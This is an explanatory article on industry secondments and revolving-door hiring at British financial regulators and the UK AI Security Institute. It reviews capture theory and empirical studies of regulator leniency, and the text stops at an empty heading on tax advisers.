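# Industry secondments to regulators and the risk of capture in AI oversight

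## How industry staff come to work inside financial regulators and AI institutes

A secondment is a temporary posting in which an employee of one organisation works for another and is due to return afterwards. Regulators use secondments to borrow expertise from the industries they oversee. For example, a banker may spend two years at the body that regulates takeover bids, or a competition lawyer may spend six months at the competition authority. British financial regulators have relied on secondments for decades. Since 2023, governments have also set up institutes to test advanced AI systems. These institutes have even more difficulty getting the expertise they need, because much of it is concentrated in a few companies that pay better than government does.

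A person on loan is called a secondee. An inward secondee comes to the regulator from a firm, and an outward secondee leaves the regulator to spend time at one. Both are part of the revolving door, the movement of people in either direction between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. This movement raises the fear of regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads an overseer to serve private interests against the public interest. The revolving door does not always lead to capture, and an industry can also capture an overseer that has never hired from it, for instance by controlling what information the overseer sees.

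In a typical secondment, the home firm remains the secondee's employer, while the host directs their daily work. The two organisations agree whether the firm covers the full salary or bills the host for some or all of it. The secondee therefore takes instructions from a manager at the regulator but relies on the firm for promotion and, depending on the terms, for pay.

Industry knowledge also reaches oversight bodies by other routes, and the conflicts of interest differ with the route.

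| Route | Who employs the person | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secondee | The home firm | The person goes back to the firm |
| Fixed-term or permanent hire | The oversight body | No firm is holding a job open; a fixed-term hire must find a new one when the contract ends |
| Outside adviser | Usually another organisation, or the adviser is self-employed | The adviser's other work and investments carry on throughout |
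| Company partnership | Each side keeps its own staff | The company supplies access, data or joint research for as long as the agreement lasts |

A secondee's interest is the easiest to spot because it lies with one known firm. A hire has left the old employer but may still own its shares, and a hire on a two-year contract will soon be looking for another job. Advisers can have current business interests while they give advice. A partnership can make a whole institution dependent on a company, even if everyone inside is scrupulous.

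### The Takeover Panel

The clearest British case of regulation by secondee is the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, or Takeover Panel, which writes and administers the rules for bids to buy UK-listed companies. Those rules, the City Code, have three aims, according to Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026). Shareholders of the same class must get equal treatment and enough information to decide; nobody may create a false market in the shares; and the target's managers may not frustrate a bid without their shareholders' consent. The Panel leaves the company and its shareholders to judge whether a bid is a good deal, and leaves competition questions to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

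This limits how much a biased official could help one side, but in a hostile bid a ruling on timing or disclosure can still matter a great deal to the side it goes against.

The Panel Executive, a full-time body, makes the day-to-day rulings. Herbert Smith Freehills' undated *Guide to UK Takeovers* describes it as "composed largely of secondees from various City institutions". Secondees have also held the top post, Director General. Derek Shakespeare, Deutsche Bank's chairman of mergers and acquisitions for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, took the role on 1 August 2026 on a two-year secondment from the bank (Takeover Panel, 2026). Simon Lindsay, then head of UK mergers and acquisitions at Citigroup, joined on the same terms in July 2018 (Takeover Panel, 2017). Peter Kiernan of the investment bank Lazard took the post for two years in December 2009, according to Insurance Post's *Appointment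 at Takeover Panel*.

Law firms supply the Panel's Secretary, one of the Executive's senior case officers. Slaughter and May lent a partner from 2006 to 2008 and another for two years from September 2023. In 2017 the job passed from a partner at Addleshaw Goddard to one at Clifford Chance. *Clifford Chance partner named new secretary of Takeover Panel* (2017), a trade-press report, also mentions secondees from Travers Smith and Skadden working beside the Panel's permanent employees. Recruits from banks may not be secondees. In March 2026 the Takeover Panel (2026) named Sian Evans, who held Lindsay's old position at Citigroup, as a Deputy Director General, but did not say whether Citigroup would keep a place for her.

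The Panel proper, which has up to 34 members, sits above the Executive. According to the Takeover Panel's account of its membership, trade and business bodies such as UK Finance and the Confederation of British Industry had the right to fill ten of the seats in 2025. One of them, the Association of British Insurers, gave up its right at its own request in May 2026, according to Walker Morris' *Capital markets update May 2026* (2026). The members in 2025 included a co-head of global mergers at Goldman Sachs and a former general secretary of the Trades Union Congress. Most members have other jobs, so they resemble outside advisers more than secondees, but they hold real power. Some sit on the Code Committee, which writes the rules, and others on the Hearings Committee, which reviews the Executive's rulings. Nobody who has served on the Code Committee may later join the Hearings Committee.

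The Panel probably draws its staff from the City largely for historical reasons. It has overseen takeovers since 1968, at first under a code with no statutory force, according to the official notes on *Part 28* of the Companies Act 2006. It therefore needed bankers and lawyers to accept its rulings, and they are more likely to accept them from people who do the same work. Parliament has since put the Code on a statutory footing, but the staffing pattern has remained. Another reason is that parties must observe the Code's spirit as well as its wording, so a case officer has to recognise manoeuvres that are technically within the rules but still unfair, and someone who has recently run bids has seen many of them. This closeness to the City has long invited suspicion. In *Marriage guidance*, a 2005 interview with Richard Murley, then Director General, Power remarked that outsiders easily pigeonholed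 the Panel as a relic of the City's "old boys' network", and that Murley and other key members of the Executive were not permanent staff.

### The Financial Conduct Authority and the competition authority

Elsewhere, secondees supplement a permanent workforce. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, took in 25 people from the four largest accountancy firms (Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and EY) in 2014 and sent five of its own staff to them. Accountancy Age's *FCA defends secondments with ‘Big Four’ accountants* reported these figures from a freedom-of-information request. They are more than a decade old and leave out the other professional and financial companies with which the FCA said it also exchanged staff.

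Each secondee to the FCA signed a code of conduct and a confidentiality agreement, and the FCA denied that the postings created any conflict of interest. But it said that it did not mean to stop a secondee from "using the benefit of the secondment on their return to the firm". That could include general information about the FCA's policies and practices, but not its confidential internal workings. An accountancy firm that lends someone to the FCA therefore gets back an employee who knows more about the regulator's policies and practices, which the FCA regards as a legitimate part of the exchange.

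At the CMA, the posts secondees fill are a better guide to the risk than their number. The CMA had 23 industry secondees in the financial year 2022/23, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Thirteen worked in legal services, nine in the office of the chief economic adviser and only one in enforcement. Lawyers and economists work on cases too, so secondees outside enforcement may still be close to decisions about individual companies, even if the CMA meant to keep them at a distance. The CMA also runs a placement scheme for lawyers from UK firms, whose stated aims include giving them insight into casework. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, a register of senior appointments for the middle of 2025, lists twelve of these lawyers on postings of five to eight months.

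### How the UK AI Security Institute recruits

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has brought in people from industry mostly by hiring them outright. It is a research organisation inside the UK government that tests advanced models. It has over 100 technical staff and, by its own figures, £66 million in funding a year.

Its recruitment depends on an exception to the rule that civil service jobs go to the winner of a fair and open competition. The law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. A secondment counts as an exception even if the secondee won an open competition for the post.

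Secondment is common at senior level across government. Of the 19 appointments and extensions in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* for December 2025, 16 were secondments. One placed an "industry secondee" at the Treasury to work on reform of the Consumer Credit Act, which governs lending to consumers.

By contrast, the Commission's register for mid-2025 lists 15 people at UK AISI, all on 24-month temporary appointments and none on secondment. Their jobs ranged from head of testing and head of alignment (research into making AI systems behave as intended) to software engineer and chief information security officer. The register covers only senior pay, so it leaves out other staff and does not rule out secondees. In December 2025 the Commission approved a 24-month secondment for a research scientist at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology,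 the department under which the government founded the institute, but it did not publish the scientist's unit or home employer.

Speed was a large part of the case for this approach. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission that it was competing for some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who expect to go from application to first day in about a week. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the two bodies then piloted "class approvals". A department ordinarily needs the Commission's prior consent for each senior exception. Under a class approval, the Commission agrees to a type of role and a way of filling it before anyone knows who the candidates will be. The institute may then appoint people within those limits if they pass several technical and behavioural interviews and it reports each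 appointment. The Commission began with a few posts, allowed more once it was satisfied with the reporting, and has since extended the method to other organisations.

A researcher hired on a fixed term is employed only by the government and has no obligation to return to an AI company. But a 24-month appointment puts the researcher back on the job market fairly soon, and the most likely employers include the companies whose models the institute tests. In that respect, a fixed-term hire is more like a secondee than like a career official.

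### Who leads the institute

The AI Security Institute's present leaders come mainly from government. Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, when the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had founded a technology start-up, but he had also advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024 and led the effort to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, is a career civil servant who previously ran the institute's research unit as deputy director. Both men appear as Directors in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute posted on 30 November.

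Industry experience at the AI Security Institute is concentrated on the scientific side. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back from full-time work and became Vice-Chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. So former industry people have had most influence over what the institute tests and how, and its usefulness as an overseer depends on those choices.

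### Access without legal power

UK AISI is not a regulator. It doesn't issue licences or fines, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It can test models before their release because the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, agree to it. It has no penalties to waive, so leniency would take a different form from leniency at the FCA. A captured institute might avoid an awkward line of testing, soften the wording of a result or keep a finding private.

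The AI Security Institute says its partnerships with the labs give it early access to leading models and "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, while the companies get help making their systems safer and more secure. It has also signed a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, where some of its senior staff used to work. Experience at a lab may well make a tester better at the job, but that tester now works for a body that needs the lab's continued goodwill. The institute would need that goodwill just as much if its staff were all lifelong civil servants.

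That goodwill proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration then reversed course (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and access resumed after 17 days. British law did not require either company to restore access, and Parliament would have to legislate to create such a duty.

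## Three views on industry staff inside an oversight body

Writers on AI oversight disagree about the effects of staffing an oversight body from the industry. Some think the body cannot do its job otherwise. Others expect it to gradually come to favour the industry. A third group considers staffing secondary, because no hiring policy can fix the weakness of a body that sees models only when companies agree to show them.

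### Why an overseer may need industry staff

Moritz von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, that almost all the expertise AI regulators need is inside the companies they oversee. Anyone testing a new model has to know how the labs train and safeguard their models, how to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show, and when a reassuring result only means that the test was too easy. The labs publish some of this knowledge, but people learn the rest by doing the work.

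An overseer without industry staff has to take the company's word. Von Knebel calls this danger information capture. A firm can overwhelm an agency with complex material or hand over only the evidence that suits it, and an agency that cannot check the claims ends up deciding on the industry's data alone. Keeping industry people out may therefore prevent one kind of capture but lead to another.

Low public pay and slow hiring help keep technical knowledge in industry. Fortune (2024) reported that, to speed up hiring, the US federal personnel office let agencies hire directly for four kinds of AI-related job, without the usual ranking of candidates or preference for veterans. UK AISI's class approvals serve the same purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with drawing leading technical people into government for less than the private sector pays, and regard its technical staff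 as its most critical asset.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly attributed the institute's work so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and urged the government to protect both. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. That figure shows that the institute can test models, but not how well it would have done so with other staff.

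Secondments can also bring in people who would never leave a company for good. Von Knebel thinks a well-designed scheme can build real expertise inside a regulator. But he warns that using secondees may deepen an agency's dependence if it builds no capacity of its own, since their knowledge then leaves with them.

Economists have also argued that officials who hope for an industry job have a reason to master their subject, because industry pays for expertise. This is known as the schooling hypothesis, and Yeon-Koo Che formalized it in "Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion" (1995). A government that bans later jobs in the industry removes a motive for leniency, but it also removes part of the reward for becoming good at the work, so it may do better to tolerate some risk of collusion in return for more capable officials. Running a demanding investigation can even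 help an official get hired, since a bank that wants help with the next inquiry has reason to hire the person who ran the last one. But expertise is worth more when the rules are complicated, so the same motive may lead officials to complicate them.

David Salant's "Behind the Revolving Door" (1995) defends the practice on other grounds. A utility may avoid building expensive plant if it fears that its regulator will later cut its prices. A regulator who expects to work in the industry has a reason to let the firm earn a return, so the firm invests more. This argument matters less for a testing institute, which sets no prices.

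Laurence Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* extends the argument from jobs to industry influence in general. In Tai's model, an industry can shift an official's preferences towards its own either by lobbying purely for advantage or by doing work that also produces useful information. If nothing could sway the official, the industry would have less reason to produce that information, so complete immunity to capture can leave a regulator worse informed.

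### How industry ties could lead to capture

The economic theory of capture usually starts with George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Stigler held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He explained regulation as a kind of market, in which politicians subsidise an industry or keep its competitors out in return for votes and money. The industry organises because it has a great deal to gain, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back.

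A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Stigler's account also does not depend on a revolving door, so it does not by itself show that industry staff are the problem.

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews later models of what happens inside the agency. A standard version has a government, an agency and a firm. The government wants to know something about the firm, such as its true costs, and relies on the agency to find out. If the agency discovers that costs are low, an honest report will lead to lower prices and lose the firm money. The firm will pay up to that amount for the agency's silence, and it can pay with a later job. The government can respond by rewarding the agency for unwelcome findings, or by reducing what the firm gains from concealment. The model also fits a lab, a testing institute and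 the ministers who rely on its findings, with a dangerous capability in place of low costs.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof. Their definition, discussed in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly directed" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. One lenient ruling by a former banker would not qualify. Carpenter and Moss also reject the older view that incumbents inevitably buy their regulators, because newer evidence shows that capture comes in degrees. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only makes regulation less useful than it could be.

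According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely in AI because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball objected to a single central regulator on grounds of political economy as well as practicality. He proposed that government authorise several competing private oversight bodies, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

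The most familiar route to capture is the hope of a future job. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, officials treat firms that might hire them leniently. Firms don't have to make an offer that investigators could find, because officials can see which predecessors got good jobs and how they had behaved in office. Elise Brezis (2017), in *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, argues that most such conflicts are lawful but still distort the economy. She argues that officials build up "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge and connections that come with office, and that there is a market for it.

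*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the American advocacy group the Revolving Door Project, counts more than 100 former senior officials who joined the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The group wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior AI posts. Its count shows that such moves are common, but it does not identify any decision that an official softened to get a job.

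The worry is that a secondee will stay loyal to their existing employer and to friends and colleagues there. Ben Buchanan's time in the Biden administration is a looser example. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and the federal government reimbursed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The newspaper also reported that Open Philanthropy funded almost all of Buchanan's research centre, and that Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. But Buchanan's employer was a university rather than a frontier lab, and such an indirect interest is much weaker than that of a secondee whose own firm is under examination.

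Secondees can also take confidential information back to their employers. They may see a rival's unreleased product or learn where an investigation is heading, and they cannot forget it when they return. In AI testing, the most valuable secret may be the test questions, since a lab that knows them can train its next model to pass.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised a similar concern in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Matt Clifford, chair of the public research funder ARIA and a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. Onwurah asked the AI minister what would prevent commercially valuable information from being shared, intentionally or not. She also asked whether some conflicts of interest are too serious for recusal (standing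 aside from the decisions concerned). She did not allege a leak in the letter, and Clifford was a public office-holder with a second job, not a secondee.

Former employees who keep their shares in a company still gain when its value rises, even long after leaving and with no wish to return. They may therefore profit from a lenient finding about that company or a harsh one about a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field hold equity in frontier AI companies.

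Cultural capture can occur without any financial interest. Officials tend to side with people they see as members of their own group, people they look up to and people they know. James Kwak, who analysed cultural capture in a chapter on the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing regulatory capture* (2014), called these channels identity, status and relationships. A former lab researcher may be influenced through all three, but so may a career civil servant who admires the labs.

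Something like this may already affect AI evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) draws on earlier work by Miranda Bogen and others that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and lab employees. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. Evaluators who think like the labs might still test rigorously for catastrophic risks but miss everyday harms that neither group has in mind.

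### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a secondment can reverse the incentive in the schooling hypothesis. An official is deciding whether to pursue a tough case against a firm and, for simplicity, cares only about expected future pay. Pursuing the case raises that pay by improving the official's reputation but lowers it by reducing the firm's goodwill.

| Who brings the case, and against whom | Gain through reputation | Cost in lost goodwill | Net effect on expected pay |
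|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official, any firm | £10,000 | £4,000 | +£6,000 |
| Secondee, home firm | £2,000 | £15,000 | −£13,000 |
| Secondee, rival firm | £2,000 | £500 | +£1,500 |

The ordinary official gains £6,000 overall from bringing the case. A reputation for competence is worth a lot to this official, because the annoyed firm is only one of many possible employers, most of which have no stake in the case. A secondee who brings the same case against their home firm loses £13,000. They have a job to go back to, so a wider reputation is worth little to them, and the firm they have annoyed will set their pay.

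When the case concerns a rival, the secondee has little goodwill to lose and again benefits from being tough. The benefit is greater if the home firm enjoys seeing a competitor in trouble, but then the danger is that the secondee will be too tough. The benefit may disappear if the case sets a precedent. A lab's secondee might hesitate to design a severe test for a competitor's model if the home lab's next model will have to take the same test.

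UK AISI's fixed-term researchers fall between secondees and ordinary officials. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of later joining the lab under test at *p*, and that the secondee's figures apply if they join and the ordinary official's figures apply if they don't. The net gain from toughness, in pounds, is 6,000(1 − *p*) − 13,000*p*, or 6,000 − 19,000*p*, which is negative once *p* passes about 32%. Few officials would rate their chance of joining one particular firm that highly in an industry with hundreds of employers, but some researchers might when there are only a handful of frontier labs.

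The calculation leaves out supervision, the law and professional pride. An official who would give up more than £13,000 to do the job properly would bring the case anyway.

### Why dependence on companies may matter more

In the third view, UK AISI needs the labs' goodwill whoever its staff are. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that, since the 17-day interruption in autumn 2026, the institute can no longer take early access to models for granted and should develop other strengths. It could support Britain's private AI-testing firms, for example by making its open-source testing software, Inspect, an industry standard. It could also take on neglected research topics, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

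Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe fragility rather than capture. They do not accuse the institute of softening its findings, and the request to withhold models came from the White House. Dependence would become capture if the institute softened its findings to keep its access. Its managers know that the lab can withhold its next model, and they may persuade themselves that milder wording of a damaging result is justified if it lets them see that model. This could happen even if nobody involved wanted a job at the lab, owned shares in it or felt any loyalty to it.

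Kalkar and colleagues do make the link to capture, though they write about independent evaluators in general, not government institutes. Companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what the public sees. Independent evaluation therefore depends on the goodwill of a few firms, and Kalkar and colleagues think this exposes it to capture by the industry.

Labs also lose out when they refuse access, because they give up some public credit and the institute's help with safety. They would lose more if refusals were always public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no British mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a lab declines to provide a model before release.

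These worries predate the interruption. In 2024 MPs raised concerns about reports that the institute could not get access to some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) records criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

A legal right of access is the obvious remedy, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed its absence among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. But Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing in December 2026 and warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute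 supports a limited law on frontier AI safety but thinks that turning UK AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Other bodies could hold the powers under such a law.

Legal powers would not rule out capture. Stigler developed his theory to explain regulators that already had such powers. Legal powers also would not remove the need for expertise, because an institute that had the right to inspect a model but no one able to test it would still have to rely on the company's explanation.

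### What the disagreement turns on

One of the two questions of fact that divide these views is whether industry ties make overseers lenient. If officials who have worked in industry, or later move there, are as strict as their colleagues, the case for recruiting them is strong. If leniency appears mainly among people who are due to return to a firm they oversee, the problem is secondment rather than industry experience.

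The other question is whether rules can contain the risk while access remains voluntary. Recusal can keep a former OpenAI employee away from OpenAI's models, and divestment (selling a conflicting shareholding) can remove a financial interest. Neither gives the oversight body access to a model that a lab has decided to withhold. People who worry most about dependence on the labs therefore expect such rules to achieve little without a legal right of access. They would have to reconsider if a body with good rules but only voluntary access regularly published findings that hurt the labs and still kept that access.

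## What studies and documented cases show about leniency

Most research on whether industry ties make officials lenient follows people who left a regulator for a job in industry. A few studies look at people who moved from industry to a regulator, and almost none look at secondees. The results conflict, partly because researchers have compared different things.

### Officials who leave for industry

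The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) loses many lawyers to the private law firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. If these lawyers had gone easy on defendants to please future employers, their cases should have ended more mildly than their colleagues' cases. The researchers compared the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally, because 93% of cases settled and counting wins would have shown little.

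In cases that involved damages, the lawyers who left for law firms obtained more money than the rest, but they did not differ on criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The differences were clearer among those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases. Moving from the middle of the range of specialisation to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages and with about a 7% higher likelihood of both criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. This fits the schooling hypothesis. But some outcomes were weaker when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or joined firms that already employed many SEC alumni.

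The study covers only cases that the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to do a firm a favour might argue against bringing the case at all, and the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but never charged. As a sensible but indirect test for this, deHaan and colleagues examined cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would have found hard to drop. Any leniency in those cases should have shown up in the charges, but they found none.

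Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, came to a similar view of US bank regulators using much coarser data. They tracked moves between banks and regulators through published CVs and compared them with enforcement in different states. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more officials should have left when enforcement was slack. Instead, both arrivals and departures were higher when enforcement was intense, though departures were significantly fewer. But these statewide totals would not reveal an examiner who was lenient with one bank and then joined it. The pattern may also arise because banks need former regulators most when regulators are busiest.

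*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines US financial companies that hire executives with regulatory experience. Between 2001 and 2015, the number of such executives per firm in the sample rose by 24%. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares beat the industry by 0.6% on average. In the following quarter, measures of the firm's risk fell and its risk-management activity increased, especially if the recruit came from an agency that monitors the safety of financial firms.

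So these firms seem to have used their recruits to reduce risk, which does not fit well with the idea that they were rewarding past favours. But the study starts after the official has left, so it cannot show how the official behaved in office. The rise in the share price is also ambiguous, because investors might value a former regulator's friends at the agency as much as the regulator's skill.

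### Evidence of favours to future employers

Credit-rating analysts work for private companies, but like regulators, they judge firms that may later hire them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who moved to firms they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms, which should reflect the same news but not the analyst's job prospects. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings. They did not inflate the ratings of other firms they covered, so general optimism cannot explain the result. The effect was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

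The strongest evidence of favours from inside a government agency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later jobs. Many examiners leave for much better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors. Those who did granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

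Several findings count against the explanation that examiners favour a firm, and later join it, because its applications are better. Within each technical specialism, the patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners cannot pick out the easy ones. Patents that examiners granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a common but rough sign of lower quality. Examiners also granted more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, as one would expect if they were keeping several local job options open. The favouritism was greatest in years when firms were hiring.

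Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that the government should ban examiners from taking such jobs. A ban could discourage talented people from becoming examiners and, as Che argued, weaken the incentive to do good work.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons. The main test at the SEC compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed, whereas the patent study compared how the same examiner treated different firms. In a hypothetical example, an examiner who will later leave grants 70% of applications from her future employer and 60% of all others, while a colleague who stays grants 75% of all applications. The first examiner is stricter than her colleague, but more lenient toward her future employer than toward other firms. Officials who are tough on average could therefore produce both results.

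An average over an analyst's whole career can also hide a favour done shortly before a job change. Elisabeth Kempf, who summarised her study of analysts at the rating agency Moody's in *The Job Rating Game* (2019), found that those who later changed jobs did not, on average, rate their future employers differently. But according to ProMarket, their ratings of those employers got worse in their last year at Moody's.

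The nature of the decision probably also matters. A patent examiner works largely alone, and although a supervisor has to approve each decision, Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp". The applicant's law firm sees the examiner's name on the correspondence and knows who was generous, while hardly anyone else is watching. An SEC lawsuit, by contrast, is public, and a feeble one may embarrass the lawyer who brought it. One would expect favours where a single official has a lot of discretion and the beneficiary can see the decision but outsiders cannot.

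AI testing involves both sorts of decision. Several people may argue over the wording of a published report on a model, but a researcher who quietly drops an awkward line of testing may leave nothing for anyone to review. On this evidence, leniency is more likely in the second sort of decision.

These findings do not settle the question. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on departures from the SEC inconclusive, and later work has mostly clarified where to look for leniency.

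### Officials who come from industry

Studies of regulators' future jobs provide little evidence about people who arrive from a firm with no plan to go back. The best evidence on such people concerns the SEC staff who review company accounts, many of whom used to work for the Big Four accountancy firms. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) used the career histories of more than 250 of these accountants and data on over 19,000 reviews to examine what happened when a reviewer's old firm had audited the accounts.

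One study of SEC reviews measured leniency using accounts that companies later had to correct, so there was an error to find in every review. Teams that included a former employee of the company's auditor were about 30% less likely to catch the error. They asked fewer accounting questions and pushed back less on the answers. The effect weakened with time, and when the reviewer had worked elsewhere between leaving the accountancy firm and joining the SEC.

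Shared training could explain this leniency without favouritism in the ordinary sense. The reviewers were checking an old employer's clients, not the employer itself, and had no financial stake in the outcome, according to Toynbee's account for the McCombs School of Business. Someone who learned auditing at Deloitte may find accounts approved by Deloitte normal and ask no questions. A former lab researcher could share a lab's blind spots in the same way. In a related finding, Do and Zhang showed that SEC staff scrutinised a company less intensely when they resembled the person who answered for it. But they also found fewer later corrections to accounts when the SEC reviewer was a qualified accountant, so training in the industry's methods seems to help as well as hinder.

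Not every study finds a difference. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers with cases, deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were neither tougher nor softer than the others. This may be because their opponents in court seldom had such close ties to the lawyers' former employers.

### How little is known about secondees

No study seems to have measured whether secondees are lenient towards their home firms. The SEC's professional accounting fellows are the obvious group to study. According to the SEC, they often come from large accountancy firms, spend about two years in the office of the agency's chief accountant, and have the same responsibilities as its permanent staff. However, the agency requires them to cut all ties with their firms, so they are technically fixed-term hires rather than secondees.

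Some fellows still return to their old firms. *Captured*, by the American watchdog group POGO, describes how Wes Bricker left PwC to become a fellow at the SEC, returned to PwC, and then went back to the SEC, where he became chief accountant. He rejoined PwC as vice chair in 2019. His career illustrates how established this route is, but it doesn't show that he or any other fellow softened a decision, and nobody appears to have compared fellows' work with that of permanent staff.

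The programme also has defenders. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) suggests it as a model for staff exchanges with firmer safeguards. In *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door Between the SEC and Public Accounting Firms?*, Byard attributes part of the rise in a foreign company's share price when it lists in the United States to American regulators' technical knowledge. Byard has been a visiting academic fellow in the same office. The argument is suggestive at best, since American markets differ from European ones in many other ways.

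A German study comes closer to the secondee's divided position. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, which checked the accounts of listed companies, let its senior regulators sit on company boards while they were still in office. *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* (Heese, 2022) found that companies were less likely to face enforcement after they appointed one of these regulators. Better accounts cannot easily explain this, because after the appointments auditors were more likely to qualify their opinions on these companies, and a standard score for the risk of accounting manipulation was more likely to be above normal.

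Like a secondee, such a regulator had a current tie to a known company. But a director also shares responsibility for the company's accounts, and so has a stronger motive to protect them than most secondees would. Companies may also have recruited regulators just when they expected trouble.

The findings on regulators' later jobs do not apply to secondees who are guaranteed a return to their firm. These secondees gain little from a wider reputation, so the finding that departing SEC lawyers were tougher gives little reason to expect the same of them. The patent results may also mislead, though it is harder to say in which direction. Patent examiners favoured a range of firms because they could not be sure which would hire them, whereas a secondee has a reason to favour one in particular. But a manager knows from the first day which firm that is and can keep its cases away from the secondee,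 which was not possible with examiners whose future employers were unknown.

Kubic and colleagues found that the effect fades over time, but this is also less reassuring about secondees. They usually come straight from the firm and may leave before their old habits fade.

### Cases involving tax advisers

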